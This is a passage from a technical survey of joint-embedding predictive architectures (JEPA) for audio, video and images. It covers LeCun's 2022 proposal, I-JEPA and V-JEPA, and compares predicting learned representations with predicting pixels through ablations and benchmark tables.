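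*WavJEPA* (Yuksel, Tangermann and colleagues, 2025) combined a JEPA with data2vec's targets, averaged over the top 8 layers, and trained it on raw sound from AudioSet. On HEAR, a collection of audio tasks, WavJEPA scored 66.0 on a scale where a plain spectrogram scores 0. data2vec Base scored 23.6, but it had trained only on speech, so the better comparison is with HuBERT Base trained on AudioSet, which scored 51.1. Averaging several layers, as data2vec does, again worked better than using one.

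Tuncay, Labbé and Pellegrini (2026), in *BEST-RQ-2*, came closest to separating the effect of the target from that of the architecture. Their method multiplies each patch of a spectrogram by a fixed random matrix, finds the nearest of 8,192 random codes, and trains the network to predict that code's number. The target isn't learned, so it can't collapse. They trained one network that processes mask tokens along with the visible patches, as the original data2vec does, and another that has a separate encoder and predictor, as a JEPA does. They also trained Audio-JEPA, and all three used the same data for 200,000 steps. The scores are averages over speech, environmental sounds and music.

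| | Target | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | As input to an audio language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | random codes | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Encoder and predictor | random codes | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Audio-JEPA | teacher's representation | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Splitting the network while keeping the same target raised every score. Audio-JEPA, which uses a learned target, beat the split network only in the nearest-neighbour test, which classifies a sound by the labels of the most similar training examples. The comparison is imperfect because Audio-JEPA has a different predictor and kept the settings of its original release. But it suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to predicting representations comes from the split between encoder and predictor.

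### One encoder for sound and video

Baevski and colleagues hoped that a single objective would make it easier to train one network on several kinds of data. *MJEPA* (Teotia, Bardes and colleagues, 2026) did this for sound and video, training one ViT-Large with one predictor to estimate the teacher's representations of masked audio and video. The target draws on four layers of the teacher, much as data2vec's target averages several layers.

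The researchers built up the method one step at a time and measured each version's mean average precision on the 20,000-clip subset of AudioSet, using a frozen encoder and an attentive probe.

| Training | Sound only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate encoders | 30.87 | 19.84 | not tested |
| One shared encoder | 28.70 | 17.90 | 32.38 |
| Also predict sound from video and video from sound | 33.52 | 19.58 | 36.34 |
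| Also encode sound and video together | 38.89 | 25.38 | 42.90 |
| Also train on about two million extra videos, picture only | 40.00 | 29.63 | 45.31 |

When the shared encoder was trained with the same objective on sound and on video, with nothing to connect the two, it did worse on each than a specialist encoder. Teotia and colleagues then added small networks that estimate the average representation of a clip's video from its sound, and vice versa. With these, the shared encoder beat the sound specialist and roughly matched the video specialist. The largest gains came from also giving the encoder sound and video together, which added five prediction losses, for a total of nine.

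Sound seems to help with video as well. On Kinetics-400, the action-recognition test, the frozen encoder scored 84.7% after training on AudioSet and the extra videos, against 80.6% after training on the extra videos alone. Part of that gain may come from the 1.8 million additional clips rather than their sound. The masking still depends on the type of data, as it did in 2022. MJEPA hides 75–80% of the audio patches at random, but hides video in blocks that last for the whole clip.

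Two later methods for sound and video use neither a teacher nor masked patches. *AV-JEPA* (2026) takes some views of a clip with both sound and picture, and others with only one of them. It pulls the representation of every view towards the centre of the representations of the views that have both, so the encoder has to predict, for example, from the sound alone what it would have produced with the picture as well. A separate loss term, borrowed from LeJEPA, prevents collapse. *LeAVJEPA* (2026) works the same way but removes the tokens of the missing sound or picture, whereas AV-JEPA sets them to zero.

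None of these three encoders processes text. *Omni-C* (2026) uses one encoder for images, sound and text, but trains it with a contrastive loss on batches that each contain only one kind of data. It also needs a separate small output network for each kind, because with a shared one the representations of the three kinds mixed together and performance fell.

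## LeCun's proposal and I-JEPA, 2022–2023: predicting blocks of an image

Baevski and colleagues valued data2vec's target mostly because one objective could serve three kinds of data. Four months later, in June 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a general argument that representations should make better targets than raw inputs. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), named the joint-embedding predictive architecture but reported no experiments. The next year, a group at Meta that included LeCun tested part of the idea on images with I-JEPA.

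### Why not predict every detail?

LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to find out that it should slow down for a bend. He argues that the teenager already has a world model, learned largely by watching, that predicts what happens to a car taking a turn too fast. He wants machines to acquire such a model in the same way, by learning to predict the missing or future parts of what they observe.

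Predicting video pixel by pixel wastes effort, because much of a scene is unpredictable. A network that must output every pixel is penalised for getting details wrong that nobody could predict exactly, such as how the leaves of a tree will move in the wind or where the ripples on a pond will be in ten seconds. On a slide from April 2022, LeCun (2022) also pointed out that a system trained to make a single prediction will predict the average of all the plausible ones, which is a blur. For the black-or-white patch in the first section, the best single guess was grey, a colour the patch never has.

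This problem mostly doesn't arise with text. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, note that a language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, so it never has to average "left" and "right". This approach doesn't work for the next video frame, or for the next hundred words taken as a unit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{470}$ possible hundred-word sequences, far too many to list.

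Language models, however, get around this obstacle by predicting one token at a time, and BEiT had already given image patches a vocabulary of 8,192 codes. LeCun responds that tokens suit text, which is discrete to begin with, much better than they suit continuous signals such as video.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a blurry prediction doesn't imply a bad encoder. MAE's pixel predictions are averages too, yet its encoder set a record on ImageNet. LeCun (2025) still claimed that "Generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities", which is too strong if "works" means learning useful features. The argument does support the narrower claim that a pixel loss uses some of the network's capacity on details that don't matter. Experiments are needed to measure how much this hurts the encoder.

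### The energy function and the extra variable

An input has a visible part $x$ and a hidden part $y$. LeCun proposes using a function that scores how well a candidate $y$ fits with $x$, instead of a network that produces $y$. The score $F(x,y)$, called the energy, is low if $y$ is a plausible completion of $x$ and high if it isn't. Several completions can have low energy, so the model doesn't have to average them.

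Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to sum to one, so using them avoids the sum over every possible image that makes probabilities so hard to compute for images. But Dawid and LeCun acknowledge that energies come in arbitrary units, which makes it harder to read uncertainty from them or to combine two models trained separately.

In a JEPA, the energy is the prediction error between representations. One encoder turns $x$ into $s_x$, another turns $y$ into $s_y$, and a predictor estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$ with the help of an extra variable $z$:

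$$F(x,y) = \min_z \, D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance. The variable $z$ stands for whatever about $y$ cannot be worked out from $x$. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The clip before the fork is $x$, the clip after it is $y$, and $z$ records which branch the car took.

Suppose the representation is a single number, −1 if the car takes the left branch and +1 if it takes the right, with both equally likely. A car that drives straight into the ground between the branches is represented by 0. Without $z$, the best prediction under squared error is 0, so the energy is 1 for either turn and 0 for the car between the branches. Now let $z$ be 0 or 1, with predictions of −1 and +1. A left turn has an error of 0 under one value of $z$ and 4 under the other, and its energy is the lower of the two, 0. A right turn also has an energy of 0, while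 the car between the branches has an energy of 1, so the two real outcomes now have lower energy than the impossible one.

If $z$ can hold too much information, the model becomes useless. If $z$ could be any number and the predictor copied it to the output, every outcome would have an energy of zero, including a car at position 57. This is another form of collapse. To prevent it, LeCun wants to minimize the information in $z$, for instance by limiting $z$ to a few discrete values or adding noise to it.

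When a JEPA can't predict a detail, such as the texture of the pavement, either the encoder can leave it out of $s_y$ or $z$ can carry it. A model that generates $y$ itself can only use $z$, since every leaf has to appear in the output. This is LeCun's main reason for preferring JEPAs to generative models that also have a $z$.

### What training has to balance

Dropping whatever is unpredictable would make prediction trivially easy if nothing held the encoder back. LeCun therefore sets four requirements:

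1. $s_x$ should contain as much information as possible about $x$.
2. $s_y$ should contain as much information as possible about $y$.
3. $s_y$ should be easy to predict from $s_x$.
4. $z$ should contain as little information as possible.

To meet the first two, LeCun suggests VICReg, a method published the year before. Over a batch of images, VICReg requires each number in the representation to vary by a minimum amount, which rules out a constant encoder. It also pushes the correlations between different numbers towards zero. The cat-and-truck encoder in the first section output (0.9, 0.1) for one cat and (0.1, 0.9) for one truck. The second number is always one minus the first, so it adds no information, and VICReg would penalise the correlation. LeCun prefers VICReg to contrastive learning because the number of images that contrastive learning must push apart may grow exponentially with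 the size of the representation.

None of the four requirements concerns relevance. A JEPA discards what is hard to predict, and LeCun's argument works only if that is roughly the same as what doesn't matter. This holds for leaves moving in the wind, but a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is hard to predict and matters a great deal. LeCun acknowledges that the encoders and predictor implicitly determine what gets left out, and proposes steering the choice by adding outputs trained to predict quantities already known to be useful.

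### A hierarchy of predictors

LeCun also proposed stacking JEPAs in a hierarchy, called H-JEPA. The lower level makes short-range predictions from detailed representations. The upper level takes those representations as input, compresses them more, and predicts further ahead. A driver, for example, can use the movements of the wheel and pedals to predict the car's path in detail over the next few seconds. Over half an hour, those details depend on traffic lights and other cars, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive.

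LeCun intended the hierarchy for planning. An "action" at the upper level is a condition for the lower level to meet, such as being at the train station by eight in order to get to work. The lower level then searches for movements that meet it. Each search uses the predictor to work out where a sequence of actions leads and a cost function to score the result. Uncertainty makes the search need much more computation, because if the latent variable $z$ can take $k$ values at each step, there are $k^t$ possible futures after $t$ steps, or about a million with two values and 20 steps.

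The first open question on LeCun's list was whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video, and he expected the whole programme to take many years.

### I-JEPA, one image at a time

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* describes I-JEPA in full. The following example goes through one training step on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into 196 patches, using a ViT-Large, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers each.

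1. The target encoder processes all 196 patches and outputs 196 vectors.
2. The method picks four rectangular target blocks at random, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, or about 29 to 39 patches. Blocks may overlap, but suppose these four don't and that each is six patches high and five wide. The 120 vectors at those positions are the targets.
3. It picks a square context block covering at least 85% of the image, say 13 by 13 patches, and deletes from it every patch that belongs to a target. If all four targets lie inside the square, 169 − 120 = 49 patches remain.
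4. The context encoder processes those 49 patches and nothing else.
5. The predictor receives the 49 resulting vectors and 30 mask tokens, one for each patch of the first target block. All mask tokens are copies of one learned vector plus a position embedding that marks where the patch belongs. The predictor outputs 30 vectors, and then repeats this for the other three blocks.
6. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and target vectors, summed over the patches in a block $B_i$ and averaged over the four blocks:

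$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ \sum_{j\in B_i} \|\hat{s}_{y_j} - s_{y_j}\|^2 .$$

7. Gradient descent updates the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder then follows the context encoder by the same moving-average rule as in BYOL.

The context averages about a quarter of the image, or roughly 49 patches. MAE leaves the same number visible but scatters them individually, so most hidden patches have a visible neighbour. In I-JEPA, a patch in the middle of a target block may be several patches away from the nearest patch the context encoder has processed.

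*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) gives an intuition for why this should teach the encoder about objects. If the context contains the hood of a car and a target block contains the wheels, the predictor can succeed only if the encoding of the hood indicates that it is part of a car.

The predictor is also a transformer, but a narrower one, with 384 numbers per token where the encoder has 1,024. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, the ViT-Large scored higher with this narrow predictor (70.7%) than with one as wide as the encoder (68.4%). Deeper predictors also did better, with 12 layers giving 66.9% and six giving 64.0% in a separate test.

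In step 2, the target encoder processes the whole image before the method cuts out the target blocks, so each target vector includes information from the surrounding image. When Assran and colleagues instead cut the blocks out first and encoded each one alone, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 56.1% with a ViT-Huge and 1% of the labels. data2vec had also done best when its teacher received the full input, but Riou and colleagues later found the opposite for sound, so the advantage may not carry over to other kinds of data.

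I-JEPA is simpler than LeCun's proposal. It has one level and does not model time or actions. It prevents collapse with the moving average instead of VICReg's explicit terms. The only extra information the predictor gets is the position of the hidden patches, so it has no $z$ that could represent different possible contents of the same block. Litman argues that this matters less for masked images than for video, because the visible part of an image usually determines what is in the hidden part. Meta (2023) fairly described the predictor as "a primitive (and restricted) world-model".

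### How it differs from data2vec

I-JEPA has much in common with data2vec, including a slowly updated teacher that processes the whole image. They differ mostly in the student's task.

| | data2vec, on images | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| The student processes | every position, with mask tokens in the gaps | visible patches only |
| What estimates the hidden part | the student itself | a separate, narrow transformer |
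| Target | average of the teacher's top six layers | the teacher's final output |
| Hidden area | 60% of the image, in blocks of at least 16 patches | four blocks of 29 to 39 patches, each predicted separately |
| Loss | smooth L1 | squared error |
| Teacher's rate | 0.9998 throughout | 0.996, rising to 1 |

data2vec 2.0, developed at about the same time, had already split the student in this way, so the main differences left between it and I-JEPA are the averaged target, the shape of the masks and the type of predictor.

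### Results on ImageNet

Assran and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet without labels, then froze them and tested them with a linear probe. In a second test they used only 1% of the labels, about 13 images per class, and either fine-tuned the encoder or trained a linear probe, whichever worked better for each method.

| Method | Encoder | Passes over the data | Linear probe, all labels | 1% of labels |
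|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-L/16 | 1,600 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| data2vec | ViT-L/16 | 1,600 | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| I-JEPA | ViT-L/16 | 600 | 77.5% | 69.4% |
| MAE | ViT-H/14 | 1,600 | 77.2% | 71.5% |
| I-JEPA | ViT-H/14 | 300 | 79.3% | 73.3% |
| I-JEPA, 448-pixel images | ViT-H/16 | 300 | 81.1% | 77.3% |

The number after the slash is the patch size in pixels. I-JEPA beats MAE at both sizes, with far fewer passes over the data. Its lead on the full linear probe is about two percentage points for these models and nearly five for ViT-Base, where I-JEPA scored 72.9% and MAE 68.0%.

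I-JEPA compares less well with data2vec. With a ViT-Large, the two tied on a linear probe trained on all the labels, but data2vec scored almost four points higher with 1% of the labels, and I-JEPA needed a ViT-Huge to match it. CAE, which combines reconstruction with a constraint on the representations, also scored slightly higher than I-JEPA with a ViT-Large, reaching 78.1% on the linear probe.

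Assran and colleagues compare I-JEPA's best linear-probe score, 81.1%, with the nearly identical 81.0% of iBOT, which matches altered views and also predicts a teacher's patch representations. I-JEPA needed a bigger encoder and bigger images to catch up with the view-matching methods. It used a ViT-Huge on 448-pixel images, with 784 patches each, while iBOT used a ViT-Large. However, I-JEPA didn't require anyone to decide by hand which colour changes an encoder should ignore.

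MAE overtook I-JEPA after full fine-tuning on all the labels. MAE's best model reached 87.8% and I-JEPA's reached 87.1%, though MAE had trained for more than five times as many passes over the data. MAE had also overtaken DINO after fine-tuning.

Even settings unrelated to the prediction target can change scores by a point or more. Lowering the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the accuracy of I-JEPA's ViT-Large by 1.4 points on the linear probe and raised it by 1.3 points with 1% of the labels. The drop is almost as large as the model's 1.5-point lead over MAE on the linear probe.

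### Other tasks, and the one MAE won

The frozen encoders also went through five other tests, again with linear classifiers. Two use Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

| | MAE ViT-H/14 | data2vec ViT-L/16 | I-JEPA ViT-H/14 | DINO ViT-B/8 | iBOT ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 77.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| Places205 (types of scene) | 55.0 | 54.6 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
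| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 32.9 | 28.1 | 47.6 | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| Clevr, counting objects | 90.5 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| Clevr, judging distance | 72.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 53.4 | 62.8 |

On the three recognition tasks, I-JEPA is well ahead of MAE and mostly a little behind iBOT. It leads DINO by 19 points at judging distance, where matching views is a disadvantage. Cropping makes things look larger, so training DINO and iBOT to match views encourages their encoders to discard apparent size, whereas I-JEPA's training does not.

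MAE scores 3.8 points higher than I-JEPA on counting, and I-JEPA is level with DINO. Assran and colleagues don't explain this. One plausible reason is that an encoder trained to rebuild pixels has to represent every object, because omitting one increases the loss, while I-JEPA's target, a teacher's representation of a block, can leave the number of objects unclear. If so, this is a small example of the problem with LeCun's proposal, which is that an encoder can discard detail needed later.

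data2vec's column deserves as much attention as I-JEPA's. It also predicts a teacher's representations, and it does worse than MAE on four of the five tasks. Its encoder is smaller than the other two, so the comparison isn't clean. But if representations as targets were enough to produce I-JEPA's scores, data2vec should have shared in them more than it did.

Pre-training the ViT-Huge on ImageNet-22k, a larger and more varied collection, raised its species score from 47.6 to 50.5 and its counting score from 86.7 to 88.6, but lowered its scene recognition score from 58.4 to 57.8. That run was also three times as long, which may explain some of the gain. The larger ViT-Giant scored 55.3 on species but only 86.7 on counting, probably because its patches were larger.

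### Compute

Assran and colleagues trained the ViT-Huge on 16 GPUs in under 72 hours, or less than 1,200 GPU-hours. They reported that this was more than 2.5 times faster than training a much smaller ViT-Small with iBOT and more than ten times as efficient as training a ViT-Huge with MAE.

Each I-JEPA step is about 7% slower than an MAE step because the target encoder has to process the whole image, but I-JEPA needs only about a fifth as many steps. Together these figures imply that I-JEPA uses roughly five times less compute than MAE, so the claimed tenfold reduction must depend on something else, perhaps the implementations. The claim also compares complete training recipes, and MAE's 1,600 passes over the training data were a choice, since the pixel-predicting version of data2vec 2.0 had come close to MAE's accuracy with far fewer.

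### What the predictor keeps

Assran and colleagues also examined what the predicted representations contain. They froze the context encoder and the predictor, averaged the predictor's output over a target block into a single vector, and trained a separate image generator to turn that vector into a picture. The generator starts from random noise, so it can produce many pictures from one vector. Features that all the pictures share must come from the vector, while the generator fills in the rest.

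When a bird's back was hidden, the pictures consistently showed the back of a bird in the right pose, and when a car's top was hidden, they showed the top of a car. Fine texture and background changed from one picture to the next. The researchers ran the same test on the target encoder and compared the results with those from MSN, a method that matches views. MSN's pictures varied much more, sometimes even in the pose or the number of objects.

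LeCun's argument predicts this result. The predictor has no $z$ to choose between possible textures, and it outputs a vector that contains little information about texture. However, the evidence is only a set of example images, with no score. The researchers also averaged the vectors of a whole block before decoding, which could itself remove fine detail that the separate patch vectors still held.

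### Pixels in place of representations

The researchers tested the choice of target most directly by training a ViT-Large to predict pixels instead of the target encoder's output. With a linear probe trained on 1% of the labels, this model reached 40.7% accuracy after 800 passes over the training data, while the version that predicted representations reached 66.9% after 500.

The 26-point gap is decisive only within I-JEPA's set-up, because the pixel version was not a tuned MAE. The researchers had developed the masks and the predictor for representations, and the results in the first section showed how sensitive pixel prediction is to such choices. Large hidden blocks are probably a bad match for pixels in particular. With no visible neighbours to work from, a network can do little more than guess an average colour for the middle of a block, and it learns little from the resulting errors.

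MAE, with its own scattered masks, reached 67.1% with 1% of the labels. That figure isn't comparable with the 66.9% above because it comes from the test that allowed fine-tuning, where I-JEPA's ViT-Large scored 69.4%. So when each prediction target has a training recipe designed for it, the gap at this model size is 2.3 points on that test and 1.5 points on the full linear probe. In data2vec 2.0's own comparison, which used fine-tuning, the gap was less than one point.

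The ablation therefore shows that I-JEPA depends on its target encoder, because without it the rest of the design doesn't produce features that a linear layer can use. It doesn't measure how much better representations are than pixels as targets in general. That would require tuning the masks separately for each target and then testing both in the same way, and V-JEPA's later experiments on video came closer to this.

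### Which blocks to hide

The other main ablation kept the representations as targets and changed the masks. Each row below is a ViT-Base trained for 300 epochs and tested with a linear probe trained on 1% of the labels.

| Masking | Hidden part | Average share of the image left as context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA's | four blocks of 15–20% | 25% | 54.2% |
| Single block | one block of 60% | 40% | 20.2% |
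| Random patches | 60% of the patches | 40% | 17.6% |
| Quadrants | three quarters of the image, predicted from the fourth | 25% | 15.5% |

The drop from 54.2% to between 15% and 20% is larger than the drop from changing the target, although the two tests used encoders of different sizes. All of these encoders scored well above the 0.1% expected by chance, so none collapsed completely, but they learned little that a linear layer could use. A network can evidently achieve a low loss when predicting representations without learning useful ones.

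The researchers then varied their method's settings one at a time. With one target block instead of four, accuracy was 9.0%, and it rose to 22.0% with two blocks and 48.5% with three. The context probably explains part of this, because fewer target blocks leave more of the image visible and make the task easier. In the worked example above, one target block would leave 139 patches visible, two would leave 109 and three 79. But too small a context also hurt, and accuracy fell to 31.2% when the context square was allowed to shrink to 40% of the image. The best context had few patches spread widely, which matches the researchers' explanation that it should be informative about the whole scene.

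Accuracy was just as sensitive to block size, for which the standard range is 15–20% of the image. Lowering the bottom of the range to 12.5% reduced accuracy by 12 points, and raising the whole range to 20–25% reduced it by 15.

This ablation tested each alternative masking strategy with only one setting, so it can't rank the strategies in general. Random masking in particular might have done better with more patches hidden. Random masks had hurt data2vec 2.0's results very little, although that was after fine-tuning, which tends to shrink such differences. I-JEPA avoids hand-designed colour changes and paired crops, but the ablation shows that its blocks also have to be designed, with the right size, number and spacing for photographs. Riou and colleagues' results on sound suggest that other kinds of data may need their own search for suitable blocks.

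## V-JEPA, 2024: the same objective on video, and a closer comparison with pixels

I-JEPA did not settle whether predicting representations works better than predicting pixels. Its pixel-predicting version scored 26 points lower, but it used masks and settings that suited representations. In February 2024 Meta released V-JEPA, which applies the same design to video, and Bardes and colleagues used it for a fairer test. They trained the same network twice on the same videos with the same masks, once to predict representations and once to predict pixels, and tuned the learning rate for each. Predicting representations still scored higher, but by 5.1 points at most, and the two versions practically tied on a test of motion.

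### Blocks that last the whole clip

V-JEPA takes 16 frames from a video, sampling every fourth frame, which covers about two seconds. Each frame is 224 by 224 pixels. A token is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels that spans two sampled frames, so a clip becomes a grid of 8 time steps, 14 rows and 14 columns, or 1,568 tokens.

Neighbouring time steps are about a quarter of a second apart, so most things hardly move between them. If a mask hid a cup in just one time step, the network could copy the cup from the step before or after. V-JEPA therefore extends each hidden block through all eight time steps. The nominal masking ratio is about 90%, which leaves about 157 tokens visible.

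One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw two masks for the clip. The short-range mask combines eight blocks, each covering 15% of the frame, and the long-range mask combines two blocks, each covering 70%. Blocks may overlap.
2. The teacher processes all 1,568 tokens once, and its output supplies the targets for both masks.
3. For each mask, the student processes only the tokens outside the blocks, nominally 157 of them.
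4. The predictor, a transformer with 12 layers and 384 numbers per token, receives the student's 157 vectors and 1,411 mask tokens that mark the hidden positions. It outputs one vector for each hidden position.
5. The loss is the average absolute difference between predicted and target vectors over the $M$ hidden tokens:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k\ \text{hidden}} \|\hat{s}_k - s_k\|_1 .$$

6. Gradient descent updates the student and the predictor. The teacher follows the student by a moving average whose rate rises from 0.998 to 1.

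I-JEPA used squared error. Bardes and colleagues switched to absolute error for V-JEPA because training was more stable, so the best possible prediction is the conditional median described in the first section. V-JEPA also predicts the whole hidden region in one pass, whereas I-JEPA runs its predictor once per block. V-JEPA 2 kept this training method and updated the settings, as *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) points out.

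The 90% figure is approximate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, measured the masks that V-JEPA's public code draws. The short-range masks hide 63% of a clip on average and the long-range masks 81%. The code then trims every mask in a batch to the length of the shortest, which discards more visible tokens, mostly from the end of the clip. With batches of 32, this left 349 visible tokens under the short-range masks and 102 under the long-range ones, so the student trains on two tasks of quite different difficulty. The trimming seems to do little harm, since a small network scored 35.1% on an action test with trimmed masks and 36.0% with intact ones.

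### Two million videos

The training set, VideoMix2M, combines about two million videos from three public sources: instructional videos (HowTo100M), the Kinetics collections of human actions, and Something-Something-v2, in which people handle everyday objects. Bardes and colleagues removed anything that overlapped with the test clips. Each network trained for 90,000 steps on batches of about 3,000 clips, or roughly 135 clips per video.

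Two of the tests come from the same collections. Many Kinetics-400 actions can be recognised from a single frame. For example, a pool suggests swimming. Something-Something-v2 depends on motion. In an example from Meta's announcement, *V-JEPA* (2024), an encoder has to distinguish someone putting down a pen from someone pretending to. For ImageNet, the researchers repeat each photograph to make a still clip of 16 frames.

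The mix of training videos affects the scores. A ViT-Large trained only on Kinetics scored 75.8% on Kinetics-400 and 63.2% on Something-Something-v2. Adding the unlabelled Something-Something-v2 clips changed these scores to 72.9% and 67.4%. Training on all two million videos gave 73.7% and 66.2%, and the highest average over the tests of any mix, though only by half a point. Training on clips like those in the test can raise a score by about four points, which matters when comparing models with different training data.

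### Pixels and representations on equal terms

For the main comparison, Bardes and colleagues trained two ViT-Large networks on VideoMix2M, one to predict the teacher's representations and the other to predict pixels, normalised as in MAE, with a squared-error loss. They trained both for 90,000 steps with V-JEPA's block masks and tried a range of learning rates and weight decays for each. They tested the frozen encoders with attentive probes, using one clip per video, and fine-tuned both networks on Kinetics-400.

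| Test | Predicting pixels | Predicting representations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, frozen | 68.6% | 73.7% | 5.1 |
| Something-Something-v2, frozen | 66.0% | 66.2% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, frozen | 73.3% | 74.8% | 1.5 |
| Kinetics-400, fine-tuned | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.2 |

Bardes and colleagues call the improvement consistent, and predicting representations does score higher than predicting pixels in every row. But two of the four differences are 0.2 points, which is too small to be meaningful when only one pair of networks was compared.

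The gain was largest on Kinetics-400, where appearance is often enough, rather than on the test that requires understanding motion. LeCun's argument would suggest the opposite, because moving leaves and ripples should make pixels a poor target for video in particular. Perhaps a network has to follow moving objects to predict either pixels or representations, since both require it to work out what is behind the masked block.

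The pixel network seems to have been a reasonable baseline. *VideoMAE* (2022), the main published method that predicts pixels in video, hides 90% to 95% of each clip in tubes, which are patches at random positions that stay hidden for the whole clip. A ViT-Large trained this way scored 69.4% on Kinetics-400 in the same one-clip test, close to the 68.6% of the pixel network trained with V-JEPA's blocks, although the two were trained on different data and for different numbers of steps.

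### Why I-JEPA's gap was five times larger

Assran and colleagues tested I-JEPA's two versions with a linear probe and 1% of ImageNet's labels, whereas Bardes and colleagues used an attentive probe and all the labels. A linear probe puts networks trained on pixels at a disadvantage, and scarce labels tend to widen gaps between encoders, so the choice of test probably explains part of the difference.

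The training recipe probably explains more of it. Xie and Alanwar compared the two targets on images with a range of masks, using a small transformer (ViT-Small), 100 of ImageNet's classes and a linear probe. Every mask hid the same number of patches and left the same number visible. They gave the pixel networks MAE's optimiser settings. Each score is the average of two runs.

| What the masks hide | Predicting pixels | Predicting representations |
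|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| Horizontal strips, one patch high | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| Twelve small blocks | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| Four blocks, as in I-JEPA | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| Two blocks | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| One block | 58.3% | 62.9% |

Predicting pixels scores 14 points higher than predicting representations under random masks. With four-block masks, predicting representations leads by 4.5 points, even with a linear probe, so block masks alone can't account for I-JEPA's 26-point gap. With the best mask for each target, representations lead by 5.6 points, close to V-JEPA's 5.1 on Kinetics-400. This supplies the comparison missing from I-JEPA's ablation, at least for small networks, though a linear probe may still understate the performance of the pixel networks.

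Networks trained to predict pixels are also much less sensitive to the choice of mask. Across the masks Xie and Alanwar tried, the pixel scores span 7 points and the representation scores span 25.

### Why the masks matter so much for representations

MAE's high masking ratio is meant to stop the model from filling in hidden patches by interpolating between their visible neighbours. When the targets are pixels, this shortcut has limits, because the pixels are fixed and interpolation never reproduces them exactly. In a JEPA, the targets come from a teacher that is an average of past students. If the student learns to interpolate, the teacher's outputs gradually become easier to interpolate, which rewards the shortcut even more.

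Xie and Alanwar tested this explanation by freezing a fully trained teacher and training new students to predict its outputs. The students scored 67.3% with random masks and 68.8% with four-block masks, compared with 42.1% and 61.2% with the usual moving teacher on the same hardware. The choice of mask therefore made little difference once the student could no longer influence its targets. However, the frozen teacher had itself been trained with block masks, so it already had good features for the students to learn. A frozen teacher can also be trained by pixel prediction, which is how *Rethinking JEPA* obtains its targets for video.

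*PhiJEPA* (2026) reports a larger test on images, using a simplified I-JEPA with a ViT-Base. The targets covered half of the image and consisted of one square and some scattered patches. Replacing the square with more scattered patches cut linear-probe accuracy from 72.1% to 50.2%.

V-JEPA's own masking experiment points the same way. Here a ViT-Large trained on the Kinetics and Something-Something-v2 clips, always with representations as the target.

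| What the student receives | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something-v2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the blocks | 72.9% | 67.4% | 72.8% |
| The same, from the first 12 frames only | 71.9% | 63.6% | 72.2% |
| The same, from the first 6 frames only | 61.3% | 49.8% | 66.9% |
| 10% of positions at random, for the whole clip | 51.5% | 46.4% | 55.6% |

The last row uses the kind of mask that works well for predicting pixels in VideoMAE, but it lowers the score by about 20 points when the model predicts representations. In the middle rows, the student must predict the rest of the clip from its beginning. This also gave worse features, especially for motion, though predicting the future might seem a more natural way to learn about motion.

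In 26 smaller experiments with a ViT-Base, Bardes and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the masks covered less of the frame or only part of the clip's duration. Masking several blocks worked better than masking one large block with the same total area, and two masks per clip worked better than one.

These findings may not hold for small networks and little data. Xie and Alanwar trained a ViT-Small on UCF101, a small collection of action clips, and V-JEPA's masks scored 35.1%, slightly below the 37.5% for random tubes. Making 100 tokens inside the hidden blocks visible raised the score with V-JEPA's masks from 36.0% to 48.7%. Many tokens in the middle of a large block are far from anything visible, and a small network may do little more than guess at them. Hiding whole frames gave the lowest score whether the masks covered 50% or 90% of the clip, which supports V-JEPA's reason for extending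 its blocks through time.

### Published video models, and tests with few labels

Bardes and colleagues also compared V-JEPA with published models that predict pixels. Among these, OmniMAE trains on both images and video, and Hiera uses a different transformer design with about as many weights as a ViT-Large. The Kinetics-400 scores for frozen encoders are higher than those above because the probe receives eight clips per video instead of one.

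| | VideoMAE | OmniMAE | Hiera | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips or images processed in training | 410 million | 2,400 million | 770 million | 270 million |
| Kinetics-400, frozen | 77.8 | 65.6 | 75.5 | 80.8 |
| Something-Something-v2, frozen | 65.5 | 60.6 | 64.2 | 69.5 |
| AVA (locating actions), frozen | 21.6 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet, frozen | 71.1 | 75.1 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
| Kinetics-400, fine-tuned | 85.4 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 85.6 |
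| Something-Something-v2, fine-tuned | 74.3 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.1 |

V-JEPA leads on most of the frozen tests, and fine-tuning mostly closes the gaps, as it did with I-JEPA. But these models differ in training data as well as in prediction target. V-JEPA's four-point lead over VideoMAE on Something-Something-v2 is about as large as the gain V-JEPA got from training on unlabelled clips from that dataset, and in the controlled comparison, predicting representations and predicting pixels tied on that test.

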